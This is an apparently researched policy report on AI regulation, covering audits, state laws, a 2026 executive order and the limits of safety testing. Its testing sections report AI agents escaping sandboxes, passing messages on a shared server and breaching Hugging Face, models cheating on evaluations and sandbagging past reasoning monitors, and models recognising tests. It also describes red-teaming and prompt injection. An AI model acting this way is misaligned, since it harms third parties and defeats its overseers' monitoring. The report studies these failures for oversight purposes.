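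The objection about the limits of the science also applies to voluntary testing. Whoever tests a model has to decide what score is dangerous, and a government agency working under a voluntary agreement has no better science to draw on than one working under a statute.

### Who would carry out the audits?

The business groups that called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" asked for certified auditors who face legal consequences for negligence, owe their clients confidentiality and work to clear standards. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. People who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are especially rare. If a law suddenly requires every large developer to hire such people, prices will rise or, worse, unqualified firms will approve systems they cannot properly assess.

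Supporters of audits reply that nobody will train auditors until someone has to hire them. Illinois gave the market about 18 months to prepare, from the governor's signature to the start of its mandate. California's two laws on auditors supply much of the framework the business groups had asked for, yet TechNet opposed SB 813, and the Chamber opposed it unless it was amended. Both had specific complaints about the bill, but it is hard to argue that audits must wait for qualified auditors while opposing the main attempt to decide who is qualified.

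Some of the missing expertise may already exist in research centres that the federal government funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends them as assessors for the government's own AI testing. The centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from developers. Using them would take time and money, and they could not audit the whole industry. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so even a few such centres could ease the shortage.

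### Different rules in different states

TechNet fears that each state will define good practice differently, and points to a bill in Ohio on independent verification organisations and a pilot programme in Connecticut. It warns that companies could face standards that are "technically incompatible with one another", which would raise their compliance costs without making anyone safer.

State laws on frontier models have so far largely copied one another, and most of the remaining differences are easy to manage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois shares New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which a developer can meet in California too. New York and Illinois also require separate filings about a company's ownership and business, which duplicates work but doesn't force anyone to build two versions of a model.

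The problem could worsen if several states required audits to different standards. Amendments to SB 813 in July 2026 tried to prevent this by letting a company reuse an audit it had commissioned for a similar regime. Agreements between states to recognise each other's audits would go further. TechNet's complaint is more convincing for ordinary AI systems than for frontier models. States have passed or considered separate rules for companion chatbots, health care and automated decisions about people, and a small software company may sell the same product in all fifty states.

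### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Competitors can learn from a published protocol how a developer tests its models, and attackers can learn where its defences are weak. The state laws allow redactions for both reasons, but companies still have to judge what an attacker could work out from what remains. The Frontier Model Forum also wants outside assessors to receive only the information they need, with particular protection for training data and model weights.

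The need for secrecy is a good argument against publishing everything but a weaker one against audits, because an auditor can keep information confidential. Voluntary testing has the same problem, since the developer must give an unreleased model to someone else. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies to examine the intellectual property terms closely before they give the federal government early access. It also warns that if they share information about software flaws with the government, someone might later obtain it by subpoena.

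The free-market critics themselves distinguish between what should be published and what should be withheld. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by the Cato Institute, accepts that officials should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide which models a testing programme covers or what criteria it uses. The same distinction would work for a company's protocol, which could tell the public what the company tests for and what result would stop a release without revealing how its filters work.

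### Can the state compel a company to describe its risks?

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state may require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a state makes a company express an opinion.

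Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, help opponents of mandates. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it upheld an order blocking a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful material and write plans to reduce that risk. A frontier developer could argue that SB 53 imposes a similar requirement, because how close a model is to causing a catastrophe is a matter of judgement on which people sharply disagree.

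The state's best reply is that those cases concerned other people's lawful speech. California was pressing companies to take positions on what their users should be able to say or read. A frontier-risk protocol describes how a company tests its own product and protects it against theft, which is closer to the safety information states already require for chemicals and drugs. SB 53 also leaves the content of the protocol largely to the company, which makes the law less effective but easier to defend.

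Courts have begun to consider disclosure laws written for AI. At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The ruling is only a rough guide to how courts would treat SB 53, because a list of data sources is more clearly factual than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

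Audit requirements are probably less vulnerable to this objection than publication requirements, because a company that opens its records to an auditor says nothing to the public. A power to block releases is more vulnerable because courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech in advance, although a model's weights may not count as speech at all. Either way, Congress would have to grant such a power clearly. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly stop a president who tried to create a licensing system without a statute.

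### Who can afford to comply?

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars in sales that a start-up doesn't have. Regulation can therefore protect the large companies it is meant to restrain, by making it harder for start-ups to compete with them.

Audit fees are small for the companies that the state laws cover in full. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay 0.06% to 0.12% of it for an audit at the lowest level of assurance, and 0.2% or more for one at the next level. A $1 million audit would be a larger burden for the smallest companies that the FRONTIER Act's July text would have covered, at 2% of revenue. But the bill would have covered only companies that spend heavily on AI, and a yearly audit at that price would add at most about 0.3% to their spending.

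Besides the fees, companies need staff to answer auditors' questions, and delaying a launch by a month can cost far more than the audit. But these costs grow with the company, so they give incumbents less of an advantage than a fixed fee does.

Small companies have more to fear from rules on ordinary AI, which often have no revenue threshold. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. A hospital might reasonably pay that much to avoid another sepsis model like Epic's first, but the expense would be noticeable for a small vendor with several products.

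Voluntary schemes can favour incumbents too, because their rules, unlike statutes, may not be available to start-ups. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that the White House showed its testing rules mainly to large companies and left out most open-source developers.

### The alternative: the order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is the most developed American alternative to a mandate. The administration had resisted safety rules until April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed officials enough that the White House changed its position.

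The order gave agencies 60 days to design a three-step process, which Ropes & Gray describes. First, a developer asks the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on classified benchmarks of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects military networks, leads work on the benchmarks, and its director makes the final decision after consulting other officials.

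If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. This early release is meant to let organisations such as banks and utilities use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers can use it. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get access first.

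The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers can decline to take part, and the order sets no penalty if they do. It also creates a clearinghouse where companies and the government can share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs.

This design avoids several objections to mandates. Legislators don't have to define what makes a model safe, officials can change the benchmarks without amending a law, and developers don't have to publish anything. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, though, so a model could pass them and still help someone make a biological weapon.

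#### What happened in practice

Ten days after the executive order, the Department of Commerce used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. The restrictions formally applied only to foreign users, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public altogether, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). NDTV reported that the Commerce Secretary lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, saying Anthropic had dealt with the government's safety concerns.

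Then, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly have treated the request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

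People who usually oppose regulation reached the same conclusion as the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the programme an involuntary licensing regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also questions whether export-control law, which Congress wrote for goods and technology leaving the country, gave the government the authority it claimed over Anthropic's models.

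The scheme was at least fast. GPT-5.6 was approved twelve days after its limited release, and any audit above the lowest level would take far longer. But nobody outside the process can tell whether officials learned anything useful in that time.

In May the James Madison Institute warned against giving the government the power to hold up model releases, a power it said "will inevitably become a tool of political power". It argued that companies should instead share new models with federal testers voluntarily a few weeks before release. Within two months, the administration had delayed or restricted models from two companies without any new law. The warning was sensible, but it is now at least as good an argument for legislation as against it, because Anthropic had none of the protections that a statute could have given it.

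#### A secret framework

Agencies finished the detailed rules for the programme at the end of July. On August 4, White House staff went through them with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would not publish them. Some of the contents leaked to reporters anyway, as described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly.
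- It excludes open models, which anyone can download, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30-day review, a covered model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

The exemption for open models is odd on safety grounds, because nobody can recall these models once they are released. It may reflect how hard they are to restrict without a mandate.

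Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, as Allen explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government agreed in September to a narrower request, but on October 30 it refused to release anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index that came with the refusal lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, for material that other laws protect and for privileged internal discussions.

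There is a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, since a published list of dangerous tasks would help attackers and let developers train models to pass. Keeping the rules secret is much harder to justify. Londoño points out that people want outside testing because it gives them a reason to trust a model, and a secret evaluation by unknown evaluators can't do that. Critics may also suspect favouritism if the government approves a model, or revenge if it holds one back.

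The Federation of American Scientists adds that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. There are also no published criteria for trusted partners. The Center for American Progress gives a deliberately partisan example: the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election, refuse the Democratic National Committee, and tell nobody. There is no evidence that it has done so, but the public would have no way of knowing.

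These complaints are about how one administration has run a voluntary programme. Another could run it openly by publishing the framework and reporting each result in a sentence or two, while keeping the test questions classified. The law allows this but doesn't require it.

### Agreements with government testers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran a more open version before the order. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the first two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements cover evaluations before deployment and require no statute. They let experts with access to government knowledge advise developers on dangers such as cyberattacks.

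The lack of a statute is also their main weakness. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that none of CAISI's current responsibilities is written into law, so an administration can redirect the centre whenever it likes. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while the White House put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

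By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of starting, and the next resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear politics will influence the findings, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

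The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute, the American centre's counterpart, in 2023 without legal powers to demand a model, so it too relies on developers' cooperation. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. The comparison suggests that a voluntary tester can do substantial work if it has a stable budget and the government doesn't interfere. But the British institute depends on American companies for access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the White House's secret framework prevents developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could lose early access to the models it most needs to test.

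### How companies use outside assessors

Developers also hire private assessors. The Frontier Model Forum describes three reasons why its members do so.

One job for an assessor is to confirm the company's own work. The assessor might rerun tests whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold, or check whether a test measures the right thing. A quiz on pathogens, for example, may show that a model knows microbiology without showing whether it could help someone build a weapon. An assessor can also look for gaps in the company's whole safety argument, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

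Another reason to use outside assessors is to see whether a different method supports the company's conclusions. METR, for instance, tests how well models work autonomously, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is scheming against its developers. Other assessors attack the safeguards as a criminal would. The last reason is to borrow expertise. A developer may ask biosecurity specialists to design a test that its own staff could not, though they are then helping with the internal assessment more than checking it.

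Flexibility is the best practical argument for voluntary assessment. A developer can bring in a biologist for one model and a cybersecurity expert for the next, and spend most on the models closest to a danger threshold. In a compliance audit, the same money may go towards paperwork.

But the developer decides when assessment is appropriate, how deep it goes and what access the assessor gets. The Forum describes practices that its members use or have considered, so its account doesn't show how often any member uses each one. A company under pressure to launch can skip the assessor, and its customers may never find out. A legal minimum would still leave developers free to do all the specialised work that the Forum describes.

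### Liability, insurance and procurement

Some opponents of mandates would rely on legal liability instead. If courts make developers pay for the harm their models cause, developers have a reason to test without being told how, and insurers could charge careless companies more. Liability works best for frequent, moderate harms whose cause is easy to trace. It works badly for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and insurers have no past losses to base a premium on.

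Government approval could also complicate liability. Londoño asks whether a developer whose false safety claim passed government review would still have to pay for the damage. On the other hand, Ropes & Gray expects widely used voluntary practices to become the standard of care for courts and business partners, so a company that stays out of a voluntary programme may still be held to that standard later.

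Buyers can also demand evidence. California has begun work on certification for companies that sell AI to the state, and the federal rules for high-impact AI already affect vendors through the agencies that use their products. Procurement requirements work well for systems such as Epic's, because a hospital is a large customer and can test the product on its own records. They protect less against misuse of a model, because the victim of a cyberattack is usually not the developer's customer.

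Tests are still necessary with any of these tools, because courts, insurers and buyers need reliable evidence about a system. Much of that evidence will come from the evaluators and auditors that the mandates would require.

### Should federal law override the states?

Trade associations have long wanted Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national standard, but it has been hard to agree on what the standard should contain. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose sponsors had offered almost nothing to replace the state rules.

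That December, President Trump tried a different approach, an executive order that asked his advisers to work with Congress on a uniform framework that would override state laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It also told federal agencies to challenge state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed barring states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In return, it offered the states' supporters federal disclosure rules and audits for large developers, and $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft also counted some safety incidents that had not yet hurt anyone, which the state laws generally don't. But it left out models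 that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, which the state laws do cover.

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, considered the bill the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought Congress should not pass it as written. He favoured federal rules because the Department of Commerce has far more experience than any state writing and enforcing complex regulations. He was also willing to accept an override limited to the state laws that the bill replaced. But no existing federal statute uses the bill's phrase "specifically regulating" to override state law, so nobody knows how broadly courts would read it.

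The uncertainty matters most for laws that affect a model both before and after release. The draft defined development to include testing a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy, so it would probably have covered the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft exempted rules on how companies offer AI to the public. But if a state bars chatbots from encouraging self-harm, and a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court could treat the law as a rule about either use or development.

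The bills have since changed in the states' favor. Under all three main proposals in early December, federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. California or New York could then fix weaknesses such as the narrow definition of a safety incident without waiting for Congress.

For TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce, the current bills may be worse than no federal law. Both groups wanted one set of rules to replace many, and the bills would add another. If Congress passes one of them, a large developer in 2028 could answer to a new federal regulator and still have to hire an auditor to comply with Illinois law.

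## Can today's tests show that an AI system is safe?

Companies, auditors, regulators and customers rely on tests to decide whether an AI system is safe enough. A safety protocol describes the tests a company will run, an auditor repeats some of them, and a government that blocks a release needs test results to justify the decision. Tests can show convincingly that a system is dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that it is safe, and this problem has grown as models have improved. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes reliable testing before deployment as harder than it used to be.

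### Four kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, has 95 short cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty. In many such tasks, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, which a computer can check. In spring 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

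AISI also runs longer simulations. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. This shows that the model can do it, but ten attempts are too few to pin down its success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

In a second kind of test, which the industry calls red-teaming, testers try to get past a model's safeguards and make it do things its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two versions. In one, OpenAI gives Astra a fixed set of trick prompts written by other AI models and counts the refusals. Half of the prompts come from an attacker model that OpenAI did not use in training Astra, so Astra can't score well just by having learned familiar tricks. In the other, the attacker reads each reply and adjusts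 its approach, and Astra passes only if it resists every attempt. This is closer to real life, because a criminal needs to succeed only once. Skilled people can also find weaknesses quickly. Digital Today reported that testers found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards in about six hours.

Behaviour tests check whether a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity but nobody has asked it to. OpenAI built one after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation the agents had been working on and placed tempting security infrastructure within reach. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards off tried to get into that infrastructure in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

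Trials in real use come closest to showing whether an AI system is safe. They work well for a system with one job, such as Epic's sepsis model, because a hospital can count the patients the model missed. Developers of general-purpose models have to approximate such trials. OpenAI has asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a model that refuses nothing and to score how much it would help a novice. It also ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

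Within that total, Astra received more flags than its predecessor for searching for credentials, and in one flagged case it used a credential it had found to read Slack messages, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A LessWrong essay, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects to drawing any broad conclusion about a model's alignment from counts on everyday tasks. The essay is right that good conduct on routine coding is weak evidence about rare, high-stakes situations. But its objection goes too far, since a model that often misbehaved in ordinary work would plainly be unfit for release.

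### From a task to a release decision

OpenAI's assessment of Astra's hacking ability shows how test results lead to a decision. The company assessed whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A model can reach this threshold by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. Astra scored 100%, but the result was hard to interpret because information about the flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It scored models on how often they could make the target run code of the attacker's choice. Astra did this far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and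 with much less computation. It also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

The new benchmark was still easier than what the threshold requires, because it started from known flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser attack, opening a single file let the attacker run commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

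An outside evaluator, the security company Irregular, got a different result. Astra scored 100% on two of Irregular's sets of short tasks, but its successes "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", according to the company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The two teams may have used different targets or given Astra different amounts of time. The disagreement hardly matters for the rating, because a working attack proves the ability even if another team fails to produce one.

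OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards would stop people from misusing the hacking ability that Astra clearly had. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters and monitors would catch some of the rest. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and released the model on September 3, 2026, at first limiting its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Another expert could check the attacks behind the Critical rating, but the decision to release Astra relied on a forecast of how the safeguards would hold up against strangers.

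### What a clean result proves

If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. If no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately 3/n.

After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show it. A tester would need 300 million clean trials to bring the upper bound down to one failure a day.

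Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Rewording the same question 3,000 times provides much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent trials. Users also do things that no tester thought of, and attackers look for inputs that make a model fail.

An AI system that resists nearly every attack in a test can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to obey. Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's automated tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, but about 1 in 480 still worked. If each attempt were independent and as likely to succeed as those in the test, an attacker who could try 330 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may need fewer attempts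 because they learn from their failures.

Test results depend heavily on the situations that testers choose. Astra had a perfect record in the Hugging Face test. In a different simulation built by AISI, however, it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra faced hard cybersecurity challenges in this simulation after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of its actions, so it could not harm anyone.

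Both results can be correct, because OpenAI and AISI measured Astra's behaviour in different kinds of situation. A customer might use the model in a third. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to state that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Why tests miss dangers

#### Too little effort

A model may fail a test because the tester stopped it too soon. Agents work by generating tokens, which are short pieces of text, and most evaluations limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task. AISI raised those limits in *More compute, more capability* and found that about 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

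AISI also estimated the longest tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person takes. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator using the smaller budget would therefore have underestimated the same models by a factor of seven. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the error grows if evaluators keep their budgets fixed. On a health benchmark, however, every model reached its best score within the usual budget.

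Mistakes in running the test can also hide an ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts from AISI's evaluations and found some in which the model had refused the task or its tools had malfunctioned. A tester who looked only at the scores would have counted these as evidence that the model lacked the skill.

Models can also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag and found that it could avoid detection by the systems that monitor its reasoning. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being instructed to, but it makes a low score from Astra less reassuring.

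Cheating can inflate test scores, because a model that looks up the answer may appear more skilled than it is. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cybersecurity capability evaluations. Evidence that a model will cheat is also a safety finding.

#### Limited access and little time

Outside evaluators can make up for some of these problems if they have enough access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several levels of access. By default, evaluators get the models and information that the company intends to make public. For some tests, OpenAI also provides a version with fewer safeguards, or lets evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Without the less guarded version, evaluators can't easily tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. If they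 can't read the chain of thought, they may not notice that a model is deliberately doing badly.

Some experiments need so much computing power that outsiders can't repeat them. When OpenAI released an open model in 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors reviewed the method instead of rerunning the experiment, and OpenAI made changes in response. But OpenAI's contracts required assessors to get written approval before publishing findings about unreleased models, so the public might not hear about a disagreement.

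Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days to study a model, when they used to have weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often shared one connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limit. Such restrictions worsen the problem AISI measured, because an evaluator can't spend 50 million tokens on every task in three days over a slow connection.

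OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised outside safety researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported in November that the pilot programme that followed appeared much more restrictive. Even access to many files may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who receive a million documents can get no more done than those who receive none, and that they primarily need access to people.

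#### Tests that models have outgrown

When every good model gets nearly full marks on a benchmark, the benchmark can no longer show which model is more dangerous, or how far a model's ability extends beyond the hardest question. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench had this problem. High scores may also mean that developers have trained on the benchmark, as Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios.

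Harder tests are expensive. Someone asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a cybersecurity benchmark from serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about the flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, at least as much as the minimum price that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-2 audit. OpenAI avoided most of that cost by using flaws that had just become public, but such a test goes out of date within months.

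#### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It has become more common, according to Briefly's account of the International AI Safety Report 2026. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will not predict how it behaves elsewhere.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked them to distinguish tests from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUC of 0.83, the same measure researchers used for Epic's sepsis model. A simple human comparison group scored 0.92. The models did far better than chance, and stronger models have since replaced them.

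A model may recognise a test without acting differently. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, examined a related question by giving models the same tasks but telling them that different people were using them. Krywko reported that the average effects were small. But when a model took its user to be an employee of an AI company, it tended to answer more carefully and reason more critically and at greater length. The written reasoning of some older models showed that they had recognised the person. The reasoning of newer models no longer shows this, according to Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, so the change is harder for evaluators to spot.

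Astra often recognises evaluations too. Transformer noted the concern that it might behave well to pass OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI looks for cases where Astra reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, and for more serious cases where it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. This method only catches reasoning that the model writes down.

Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it placed an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

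#### Changes after the test

A test result applies to a particular model in a particular setup. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it added the instructions and software used with the model in ChatGPT. This benefits people who use ChatGPT, but a customer who connects the same model to different software might lose much of the benefit, and only a new test would show whether that had happened.

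Products also change quickly. Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A week earlier, it had corrected some of Astra's health results because the original test was misconfigured. A model can become more dangerous even if nobody modifies it, because as computing gets cheaper, more people can afford the large token budgets at which AISI found hidden abilities.

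### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, a test of AI models' dangerous capabilities caused harm. OpenAI was evaluating several models on ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access. To let them install software, OpenAI gave them access to an internal server that stored software packages.

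OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Agents began using the server as a message board, and two weeks later one of them found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

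The agents' activity crashed the server on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing. By July 8 the agents had set up a new board. Over the next few days they found exposed Hugging Face passwords, exploited unknown flaws and ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity three days later, and OpenAI connected it to the break-in on July 20.

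The design of the test made this more likely. OpenAI had turned off many of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure what the models could do without them. It also was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But they had read online that the test also checked how they found the flag, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to pass that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for similar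 shortcuts.

The evaluation revealed a danger weeks before the breach. But its score measured hacking skill, not whether agents stayed inside the sandbox, and the people who saw the first signs of escape did not realise that these signs mattered. OpenAI needed someone to look at how the agents were working and to have the authority to stop them, and a better score or a larger benchmark would not have helped.

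Other testers have had the same problem. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with agents given access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them. Evaluators need permissive conditions to find out what a model can do, but testing a model that can attack its surroundings under those conditions amounts to deploying it.

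### The model OpenAI did not release

Two months later, alignment tests kept a model off the market. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to work without human help much better than GPT-6 Astra (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

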